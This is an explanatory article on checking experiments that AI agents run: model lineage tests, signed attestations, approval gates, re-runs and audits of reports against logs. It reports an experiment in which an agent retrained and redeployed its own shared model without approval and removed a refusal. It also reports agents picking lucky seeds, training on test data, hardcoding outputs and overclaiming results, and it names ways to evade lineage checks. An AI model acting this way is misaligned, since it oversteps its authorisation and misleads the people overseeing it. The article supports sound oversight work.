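The exact p-values are valid only if the two models have the same architecture, the training method treats all hidden units alike (as the usual methods do), and nobody has shuffled the units after training. An agent that wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle them with a few lines of code, without changing any of the model's answers.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two parts of each layer that a forger would have to shuffle in the same way. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give guaranteed p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after the team had retrained individual layers from scratch.

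Thakur and Khoury avoid the shuffling problem by multiplying together the weights that lead into and out of the hidden units, because the product doesn't depend on the units' order. They then remove a pattern that all trained networks of this type share and compare what remains. The score is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two models derived from Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004.

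That gap is convincing, but the formal guarantee is weak. Thakur and Khoury call a model related if it scores higher than every model in a comparison group of $n$ unrelated ones, which limits the chance of a false alarm to

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With seven comparison models, this is 1 in 8. It also requires the comparison models to be independent, but two of the seven are versions of the same model. Someone could also deliberately disguise a model. In an attack on small test networks, a 1.5% loss in performance was enough to bring the score down to the threshold, though pushing it reliably below took a 12% loss.

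The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. It also doesn't link a distilled model to its source, because the distilled model's weights are new. An agent that trained a new model on a forbidden model's answers would therefore pass this check.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which of two related models came from the other. A model predicts its own training examples unusually well, and models fine-tuned from it inherit some of this advantage. If model F is good at predicting model P's training examples, but P has no such advantage on F's, then F probably came from P. The method needs only the probabilities that each model gives to chosen texts, not the weights. Its benchmark consists of 25 model family trees.

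*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar effect to connect a model with one training run. Language models remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. If a log gives the order of the examples, a reviewer can check whether the model assigns higher probabilities to the later ones. If the order was random, a model unrelated to the run should show no such trend. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from two open families, and all but six gave p-values of about 1 in 100 million or less.

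This method comes close to linking the weights to the recipe, because the order of the data is part of the recipe. It would work best for long training runs, since a short fine-tuning run has fewer examples and so gives weaker evidence. The log of the order has to exist before training starts. Otherwise, an agent could take a finished model, sort the examples by how well it predicts them, and present that as the training order. A positive result also doesn't show that the agent used only D, because a model trained on D and then on the test questions could still show the trend for D.

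Some tests need only a model's written answers, which helps when a company offers a model online but doesn't release the weights. *Stemma* (2026), one such test, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. A reviewer inside a laboratory should be able to get the weights, and has little reason to accept that assumption.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a key signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. Laboratories can sign models with Sigstore, a free system developed for software. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and the signature then goes into a public log.

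An attestation adds a signed statement about the file. *Sentry* (2025) applies a format to models and datasets in which the attestation lists the files it covers and their hashes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes what an attestation of origin contains under SLSA, a set of security levels for software: the system that built the file, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables, and hashes of all the inputs. For F, the attestation would name the laboratory's training platform as the builder and B, D and the training code as inputs. The platform would sign a single statement containing both the weights hash and the recipe.

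The value of a signed attestation depends on who holds the key and what the signer could observe. If the agent can sign with the platform's key, the attestation is just another statement by the agent. If the platform lists only the inputs in the settings file, the attestation will omit any dataset that the script downloads while running. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes a version of SLSA whose highest level prevents such downloads by requiring hermetic builds, which can't reach anything outside their declared inputs. That level also requires review by two people.

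A signature also doesn't show that a file is what its maker says it is. Liu and Tsai give the example of a dishonest publisher who puts a hidden flaw into a quantised model and signs it. The signature is valid, but no signature connects the file to the original weights, because another company signed those. Similarly, a laboratory can sign both a dataset and a model, but the signatures don't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently tie a statement about training data to the resulting model.

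### Comparing the plan with the run

Even a perfect lineage doesn't show that anyone approved the training. For that, the reviewer has to compare the run with the plan that the responsible person authorised. For each field $f$ of the run record, let $A_f$ be the set of approved values and $x_f$ the value that the run used. The agent needs a new sign-off if

$$x_f\notin A_f\quad\text{for any field } f.$$

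The set can contain a single value, such as B for the parent, or a range for the learning rate. For a folder name or anything else that can't affect the result, the set can include every value. The approver should keep the set narrow for whatever the approval depended on, such as a colleague's check of the data.

| Field | Approved | Used in the run | New sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | B | B | No |
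| Data | D | D and 2,000 examples the agent wrote | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0.00001 | No |
| Batch size | 64 | 64, processed in eight groups of eight to save memory | No |
| Longest example | Not mentioned; the default was 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens, the default after a library update | Yes |
| Seed | 7 | 7, with one restart after a crash | No |
| Budget | 10 GPU-hours | 9.6 GPU-hours | No |
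| Use of the model | Evaluation only | Evaluation, then a live chemistry service | Yes |

The change to the maximum example length is the easiest to miss. Both values are defaults that nobody chose, so the agent's script is the same before and after the update. But the new default drops the second half of every long example, so the model may never be trained on the end of a worked solution. Comparing the written plan with the script would not reveal the change.

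The platform can catch this by working out the full list of settings before the approver signs, using the exact software versions that the run will use. She can approve the list without reading hundreds of defaults, and the platform stops the job if any value later differs from the list. This is a kind of approval gate, a point that the work can't pass without an authorised person's consent. The platform compares the values automatically, so a person has to review only the differences.

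Some agents change the training recipe during a run. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent looks for things the network is failing to learn and responds by changing the data, the objective, the rule for updating the weights, or the architecture. A recipe hash recorded at launch covers only the part of such a run before the first change. The platform could save a checkpoint at each change and start a new entry there, which would give the lineage graph one arrow for each recipe. The approved plan could then state which kinds of change the agent may make and how many.

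A gate that monitors only training jobs also misses changes an agent makes directly to a model file, because the scheduler has no training job to report. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes language models that edit their own weights. It is safer to control the model files, for example by recording a new hash whenever a program writes to one and refusing to load any file whose hash isn't in the lineage graph.

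### An agent that retrained its own model

An experiment from September 2026 shows how training can happen when nobody has asked for it. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, the security company Irregular set up a system with two copies of one model, both loaded from the same checkpoint. One copy powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that translated plain-language requests into commands, which the agent had to maintain.

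Irregular had invented the command language, kelp, so the model couldn't have learned it beforehand. The application scored 0% on the test requests. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They didn't mention training or deployment. The agent had the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights and a way to deploy a new model.

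The agent identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it, and replaced the old version. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's ordinary code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code contained any hint of training, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

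The effects continued after the repair. Irregular showed that a retrained model could retain sensitive information from its training data and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed the model's learned refusal of one type of request. These changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

The set-up made retraining attractive because the model obviously lacked training on kelp and the agent had everything it needed to provide it. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can respond to an ordinary maintenance request by retraining a model, but it doesn't show how often agents do so in real companies, where they may not have access to the weights.

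It is debatable whether the agent broke a rule, since nobody had forbidden training and a human engineer with the same tools and the same vague request might have done the same. Still, the training was an unapproved change. A reviewer who tested only the application would see just that the translations had improved. The hash of the model in service would show that the agent had replaced it, and a diff against a plan that included no training would show that the agent had gone beyond the plan.

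### Separate permissions for training and deployment

Irregular concludes that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but that together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It advises controlling whether an agent may change a model and how someone evaluates and approves the result.

An agent with permission to train would save new checkpoints in a separate area and have no access to the setting that determines which model the services load. A person, or a system under a different account, would change that setting after tests. An agent that misjudged its task could then waste some computing time but couldn't alter the model that other people use.

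Approval to deploy should apply to one weights hash. If someone approves "the new kelp model", the agent can keep training after the tests and deploy a version that nobody examined. The tests also need to cover more than the agent's task. A model can still translate kelp correctly after it stops refusing dangerous requests, so a kelp test would have missed the lost refusal. No set of tests can cover everything that training might have changed, so the operator should keep the previous checkpoint ready to restore.

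### How many approvals can a person give?

Each approval gate takes time. Karpathy's agent runs about a hundred experiments overnight. A person who spent three minutes approving each one would need five hours, and the agent would sit idle whenever she was asleep. She would also probably stop reading closely if the first 80 requests were all harmless. Approving a request without reading it is in one respect worse than not approving it at all, because the approval looks like a real check in the record.

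Approving ranges in advance avoids most of this. The person responsible could approve one plan for a hundred runs from B on D, with set limits on the learning rate and budget, and the platform would interrupt her only if a run went outside them. Few individual actions would then need separate approval. It makes most sense where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect other people, as with new data, a larger budget or deployment. A failed run in an isolated training environment does little harm, and a reviewer can look at it the next morning.

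Wide limits have their own risk, because the approver may not foresee everything they include. For example, permission to use "any public training data" would have covered the subset of BFCL that was labeled "train" but contained the test questions. A list of approved datasets, each with its hash, would have excluded that subset unless someone had added it. With such a list, the approver also has to judge each dataset only once, however many runs use it.

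## What does re-running an experiment prove?

A reviewer with an approved plan and a full run record can re-run the experiment and see whether B, fine-tuned on D, still scores 61.4%. What she learns depends on how much of the original experiment she reuses.

A reviewer can repeat the run with the agent's own code, data and settings. A harder test is to reproduce the result by writing new code from the agent's report, without looking at the original code. She can also replicate the finding on new data, for example by scoring the model on chemistry questions written after the agent finished. The terms "repeat", "reproduce" and "replicate" have no standard meanings. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) calls running the existing code "reproduction" and rewriting it from the paper "replication".

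| Problem in the original | Would repeating the run expose it? | Would reproducing it from the description? | Would replicating it on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the score | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The agent reported its luckiest seed | Only with new seeds | Yes, with several seeds | Yes, with enough questions |
| The scoring script cut off B's answers | No | Probably | No, if the reviewer reuses the script |
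| The agent trained on the test questions | No | Yes, if the report leaves this out | Yes |
| The gain holds only for these 1,000 questions | No | No | Yes |

If re-running an experiment gives the reported number again, this shows that the recorded steps produce that number. It rules out an invented result and makes it unlikely that the record omits an important step. However, the number may still not measure what the agent claims. A faithful repeat of a contaminated run returns about 61.4% again, and a faithful repeat of a run with deliberately poor settings returns the same poor score.

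Re-running an experiment with the same seed also can't show whether the agent picked a lucky seed. If the agent tried 20 seeds and reported the best one, a re-run with that seed will score about as well, so the reviewer has to use a different seed to detect the selection.

New code is unlikely to contain the same bug as the original. Someone writing a new scoring script for the invented case would probably allow longer answers, and B would then score 60.9% instead of 58.0%. But a mismatch is harder to interpret, because the mistake may be in the reviewer's code.

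### What the older studies found

Machine learning researchers ran into these problems long before agents ran experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to run. They repeated the training ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the results into two groups of five and compared the averages. The groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016, so a reader who thought each group used a different method would have concluded that one method was better.

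There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and some will look more extreme than others. The demonstration still mattered, because researchers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson and colleagues also compared public implementations of the same methods. With one network size on the running task, three implementations of a method called DDPG scored about 5,600, 2,800 and 850. Someone who implements DDPG from its description could get a score near any of these.

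In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported on his attempts, over several years, to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he reproduced 162 of the 255, or 63.5%.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. Readability, which he measured by how often he had to reread a paper before he could implement it, had the strongest relationship with success. Success was also related to whether the paper gave its settings and whether its authors answered emails. Releasing code made no significant difference, and neither did the year of publication. The success rate depends partly on Raff's own skill and choice of topics, but the result about code is a useful warning that a research agent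 can publish every script and still describe its method too poorly for anyone to rebuild it.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) measured how much scores change when an experiment is repeated, using five tasks that included image recognition and language. The researchers varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. How the data was split into training and test examples caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the examples had about the same effect as the weights. Together, these variations were about as large as the typical published improvement. A reviewer who changes only the random seed and keeps the same data split therefore misses the largest source of variance.

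Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, studied leakage, a type of error that re-running an experiment cannot expose. Leakage occurs when training uses information the model shouldn't have, and contamination is one form of it. They collected earlier reviews from 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, which together had found errors in 329 papers.

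Kapoor and Narayanan then examined the prediction of civil wars, where several papers claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All of those claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly, so getting the same number again is not enough.

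Researchers now release much more of their work, but the released code is often incomplete. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used an AI classifier to check 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The classifier found that 77% came with code and data, and 33% also came with trained weights. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 papers from the same conference with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, but only eight had code that it could match to every result it traced.

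The agent reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of them and judged only 1.7% to be wrong, though the agent may have overlooked some code.

### Why identical code gives different numbers

Even with the same code, data and seed, a second run may not match the first. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

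A graphics processor adds up thousands of products to compute a single output. It splits the work among many small units and then combines their partial sums. The order of addition can depend on which unit finishes first or on how the software divides the work. That division may change with the batch size, the type of processor, the number of processors sharing the model, or the library version. The same question can get a slightly different result when the model processes it alone than when it's in a batch with 31 others.

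Most of these differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. Even if the model always picks the most probable next token, with no random sampling, a rounding difference can change which of two almost tied tokens it picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs varied substantially with BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but hardly varied with FP32, which keeps about seven. Small differences can also grow during training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

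In the invented case, a repeat with the same seed might score 61.2% or 61.6% because a few answers changed. A reviewer shouldn't treat such a small difference as a sign that something is wrong.

### What does an exact repeat cost?

Software can force the additions into a fixed order, but this usually makes it slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a version that uses the same order whatever the batch size. It gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut this loss to about 34%. The team also worked with another project to extend the method to reinforcement learning, so that an entire reinforcement learning run can be repeatable.

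*LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at close to normal speed, checks it with a fixed-order calculation, and redoes any part that doesn't match. This makes the overhead roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

For training, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of a widely used program for attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the slower half of that calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. If throughput fell by 37.9% for the whole fine-tuning job in the invented case, the job would take 15.5 GPU-hours instead of 9.6 and exceed its budget. Scoring 1,000 answers takes so little time that there is little reason not to make it deterministic.

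*BlockLock* (2026) guarantees identical results only for a fixed combination of hardware, software, number format and other settings. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, and found that they usually reduced mismatches but did not always remove them. One SGLang setting gave identical results on a Llama model when the batch size changed, but only 3 of 384 pairs matched when the tests compared reading a text in one pass with generating it token by token. All four settings had mismatches on a small Gemma model. *Vosti*'s own system matched every time.

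Other work aims to make results repeatable across machines. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to get the same result however many processors share the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical outputs on three generations of processor design, though only for the large multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. For now, a reviewer who wants an exact match should use the processor type and library versions listed in the run record.

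### Is 61.4% too far from the re-runs?

Suppose the reviewer repeats the fine-tuning with three new seeds and gets 59.2%, 60.7% and 59.8%. All three scores are below 61.4%, and their average, 59.9%, is 1.5 points below it.

The reported score is a single run, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.8 points. The average of $m$ re-runs varies too, but less. The standard error of the gap, meaning its typical size when nothing is wrong, is

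$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}=0.8\times\sqrt{\frac{4}{3}}\approx 0.92.$$

The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If the agent had trained one model and reported its result honestly, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten, so the gap doesn't show misconduct.

The gap fits the agent having picked its best run, since the best of 20 equally good models beats the average by about 1.5 points. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the gap is about five times as likely if 61.4% was the best of 20 runs as if it was the only run. A reviewer who thought that one agent in ten selects its results this way should now put the chance that this agent did so at a little over one in three.

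More re-runs would not settle the question. The reported score would still be a single run, so the standard error could not fall below 0.8 even after a thousand re-runs. The scheduler's list of jobs is much better evidence.

The re-runs are better evidence about the method. Their average is 1.9 points above the baseline of 58.0%, or about four standard errors, since the standard error of an average of three runs is 0.46. If the baseline is sound, fine-tuning on D improves the score on this test by about two points, rather than 3.4. A different set of 1,000 questions could still shift the estimate, because the choice of data causes more variance than the seed.

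### Setting a tolerance

Before the re-runs, the reviewer should decide how large a gap she will accept. A band of two standard errors allows a gap of 1.85 points in either direction, so the average of 59.9% passes narrowly.

Many studies use a percentage of the score instead. Kim and colleagues accept results within 5% of the original, and Raff accepted 10% as a last resort. For a score of 61.4%, a 5% tolerance is 3.1 points. A re-run at 58.4% would pass, even though almost all of the improvement over the baseline would be gone. A percentage is convenient for comparing many papers, but it isn't based on the size of the claimed gain or on the noise.

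A band based on noise requires a good estimate of $\sigma$. The three re-runs have a standard deviation of 0.75, which is close to the true value, but with only three scores this is partly luck. If the reviewer had only those scores, a standard 95% band would have to extend about 3.75 points in either direction, wide enough to include the baseline. The scores of other runs in the registry can provide a better estimate.

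The width of the band also depends on the seed. For new seeds, the band has to allow for the full 0.8-point spread. For a repeat with the same seed on the same system, it should be much narrower, and if the training is deterministic, no band is needed because the new weights should have the same hash as the old ones.

### Checking part of a training run

A full repeat of the fine-tuning takes 9.6 GPU-hours. If the platform saved checkpoints, the reviewer can load one, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the checkpoints divide the 6,000 steps into 100 segments of 60 steps, each segment takes just under six minutes to repeat.

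If $k$ of the $N$ segments don't match the record and the reviewer repeats $m$ segments at random, she finds at least one of the altered ones with probability

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that every segment she picks is sound.

| Segments repeated out of 100 | GPU-hours | Chance of detection if 1 was altered | If 5 were altered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 42% |
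| 20 | 1.9 | 20% | 68% |
| 45 | 4.3 | 45% | 95% |
| 95 | 9.1 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Random checks usually catch changes spread over much of a run, but they can easily miss a single altered segment, which may be all an agent needs to cheat. With a batch size of 64, a segment of 60 steps covers 3,840 examples, so the agent could train on all 1,000 test questions almost four times.

The reviewer can improve her chances by always rerunning the last segment and any in which the weights moved unusually far, then choosing the rest at random. The platform should record the hashes of all the checkpoints before she chooses. Otherwise, an agent that learned which segments she had chosen could rerun those honestly and replace the originals.

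The checkpoints take up a lot of space. To resume exactly where training left off, the reviewer needs the weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. For a model with 4 billion weights, each checkpoint takes about 40 gigabytes, or 4 terabytes for the whole run.

A matching segment proves only that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the agent openly listed the test file among its training data, every segment will still match, so someone also has to compare the training data with the test file.

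### Proofs of training

Proof-of-learning formalizes this kind of check for cases where the verifier doesn't control the machines, such as when an outside auditor checks a company's claim about its own model. The company hands over its checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings. The verifier repeats some segments of the training and accepts the proof if each one ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The scheme was meant to ensure that inventing a convincing training history would take at least as much computing as real training.

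Researchers found ways to forge some of these proofs with false training histories that passed the checks and took much less computing than the training they supposedly recorded. The main weakness was the tolerance. Rounding differences build up, so the verifier has to accept checkpoints that are slightly off. A forger can exploit this, for example, by inventing a long series of checkpoints so close together, with a learning rate so small, that each recomputed checkpoint falls within the tolerance whatever data went into it.

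Deterministic training would block this kind of forgery, because the verifier could require an exact match. Both sides would need the same type of hardware and the same software, and the company would have to accept slower training.

Related schemes try to verify the training data. The company commits to a hash of the data and its order before training. Afterwards, the verifier re-runs some segments of training and tests each checkpoint for memorization of the most recent training examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the same effect to link a model to a training run. Such tests are better at exposing a large substitution than a small addition. Adding a few hundred examples hardly changes memorization of the other data, but it can invalidate the result if those examples are test questions.

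These schemes are less necessary inside a laboratory, where the platform can record the data and checkpoints itself. This takes less work than proving afterwards what they were. A reviewer then needs to re-run segments only to check the platform's record.

### Can AI agents do the re-running?

Checking an experiment takes labour as well as computing time, and AI agents can now do much of the labour. They are very good at running code that is known to work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data of published papers and asked for specific results. The best agent got all 39 tasks right, and the next four got 97.4%. In a small randomised trial with 20 papers, people working with an agent took less than half as long as those working alone.

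In 20 tasks from an earlier version of the test, an agent could find the answer without running the experiment, for instance by reading a results file already in the folder. A reviewer who asks an agent to repeat an experiment should therefore delete the old outputs first.

Agents do much worse when nobody has checked that the code works. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and set one target result for each, with a tolerance and a computing budget. Each of four agents attempted every paper once.

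| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---:|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data but no weights | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

The experiment left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do. The failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so computing time was not the obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

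The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate AI auditor that traced each number back to the run behind it confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which at most ten were real. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, but the auditor confirmed 27. A reviewer should therefore check an agent's re-run as carefully as the original experiment. This need not be expensive, since an attempt cost about $12 on average and each confirmed reproduction about $66.

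Most agents used to be unable to write an experiment's code from its description. In 2025, Kim and colleagues removed parts of the code from published projects and asked agents to write the missing code. The best agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another test from early 2025, in which the best agent scored 27% at replicating a subset of the machine learning papers, and people scored 41%. It reports finding no later results for that test.

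Agents have improved since, partly through training for this purpose. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) removed individual figures from 100 papers to make 310 tasks. The agent had one hour to recreate the missing figure by running its own, usually smaller, version of the experiment on a seventh of a processor. A model with 27 billion weights, trained on such tasks and using GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant, did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on.

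An AI judge gave these scores, and human experts also preferred the trained agent's work where the judge had scored it higher. The judge rated the quality of the whole attempt, including honesty and experimental design, so the scores don't show how often the agent reached the right answer. Falck and colleagues also saw the untrained agents take more shortcuts, such as writing the expected output into the code instead of implementing the mechanism that should produce it.

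### What agents found in published papers

Agents can check research on a scale that people never could. In 2026, Hugging Face organised a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test papers from the ICML conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that they examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one refuted or disputed claim in 23%. It confirmed 266 papers in full.

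Some of the errors were real, such as a training objective in the code that differed from the one in the paper. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the supposed refutations. Many other cases remained unresolved because materials were missing or the agents had tested a claim only at small scale.

The US company SAI used agents to check all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks. It could reproduce more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). The eight are out of 105 completed attempts in that report, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims in 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), so the exact rate is uncertain.

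The reasons for failure are more informative. Some projects lacked important files, and four papers depended on AI models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Another paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but 6.31% of the weights in its published checkpoint had been trained. Comparing the checkpoint with the model it was trained from would reveal this without a re-run.

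*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an AI workflow on the code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. A flag can concern a number in an appendix, so this count doesn't show how many articles reached wrong conclusions.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result does not by itself show that the paper is wrong. In *RECLAIM*, 76 attempts followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Because no people had repeated the same work, Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent, the seed, the hardware or an error in the paper.

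Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results and mistakenly confirms 5% of unsound ones. A successful reproduction is then strong evidence that a result is sound, because it is about eight times as likely for a sound result as for an unsound one. A failure is only 1.6 times as likely for an unsound result as for a sound one, because the agent also fails to reproduce most sound results. Failure is therefore much weaker evidence, and a reviewer should treat it mainly as a reason to look for the cause.

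## Does the written report match what was run?

Re-running an experiment can confirm a number, but an agent's report also describes the method and draws a conclusion, and the agent decides what to leave out. A report can therefore mislead readers even if the platform logged every run and every score repeats. In the invented case, this could happen in four ways:

- The number has no source. The report gives 61.4%, but the only logged evaluation of the submitted model gave 60.4%.
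- The described method differs from the code. The agent writes that it removed duplicate examples from D, but the function for doing so never ran.
- A failed requirement is missing. The plan called for five seeds, but the agent trained one model and doesn't mention the other four.
- The conclusion is wider than the test. The agent writes that the model is now better at chemistry, but all 1,000 questions concern organic chemistry.

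### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose the agent's abstract contains this sentence: "After removing duplicates from D, we fine-tuned B and raised its accuracy on the test set from 58.0% to 61.4%." A reviewer first splits it into claims that can be true or false independently, because a single verdict on the whole sentence wouldn't show which part was wrong. The claims are that the agent removed duplicates, that it trained B on D, that the resulting model scored 61.4%, and that B scored 58.0% under the same conditions.

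She then links each claim to a run, a file and a line. For the 61.4%, she needs the evaluation run, the file with the model's 1,000 answers and the line in the results table that gives the score. If the platform kept a provenance graph, the graph already contains most of these links. Searching the logs for "61.4" is unreliable, because another checkpoint may have got the same score, or this one may have got it on the validation set.

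Next she recomputes the number by counting the correct answers herself, because comparing the report with the results table only shows that the agent copied the number correctly. She also checks that "on the test set" means the whole test set. Suppose the scoring script crashed on 50 of the 1,000 questions and skipped them, and the model answered 583 of the other 950 correctly. The reported 61.4% is then the score on only the 950 questions. If the skipped questions count as wrong, the score on the full test set is 58.3%, and nearly all of the improvement disappears.

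To check the method, she reads the code that ran, which may differ from the latest version in the folder. Finding a function called `remove_duplicates` is not enough, because the program may never call it. Comparing example counts can be faster than reading the code. If D has 5,000 examples and the training job read 5,000, the agent removed none.

Finally, she gives each claim a verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, use three labels, which amount to this rule:

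$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{contradicted} & \text{if any required link fails}\\ \text{unverifiable} & \text{if none fails but at least one cannot be checked}\\ \text{supported} & \text{if every required link holds}\end{cases}$$

One term for a contradicted claim is "drifted", because the mismatch often develops gradually as an agent revises its work. A change of plan does not count as drift if the agent updates the method description and the conclusion to match. A claim with both a false part and a missing record counts as contradicted, because the rule checks for contradiction first.

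The reviewer's results for the invented case might look like this:

| Claim | What she finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model scored 61.4% on the test set | 614 of 1,000 saved answers are correct | Supported |
| B scored 58.0% under the same conditions | 580 answers are correct, but B's answers had a 200-word limit and the other model's had a 2,000-word limit | Contradicted |
| The agent removed duplicates | The job read all 5,000 examples, including 212 duplicates | Contradicted |
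| The agent trained only on D | The job also read a file that the agent later deleted, and only its hash remains | Unverifiable |

The 58.0% is itself correct. The claim fails because the comparison is unfair, so a program that only matched numbers would have passed it.

### How often do reports and records disagree?

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning, and all the experiments ran on computers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups and submitted a paper with code and logs for each, making 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit and were told the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry.

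An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each submission four times against a checklist for that project, and an item passed if at least three gradings agreed. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one integrity item. The paper didn't match the code in 90 submissions, and reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. In 68, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done, and in another 23 it had used held-out data during development. Many claims were also hard to check because 128 submissions lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as a dated plan or the training log for each seed.

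Lee and colleagues call the 114 submissions dishonest, but this evidence doesn't establish dishonesty. A paper and its code can disagree by accident, if the agent changed the code after writing the method section and didn't update the text. The grading was also strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a submission. But strictness doesn't explain most of the failures, because six of the nine agents still had no passing submission when the pass mark was lowered to 90% of the items.

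GPT-6-Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing every integrity item. GPT-5.6-Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, so its lead needs to be confirmed by a different judge.

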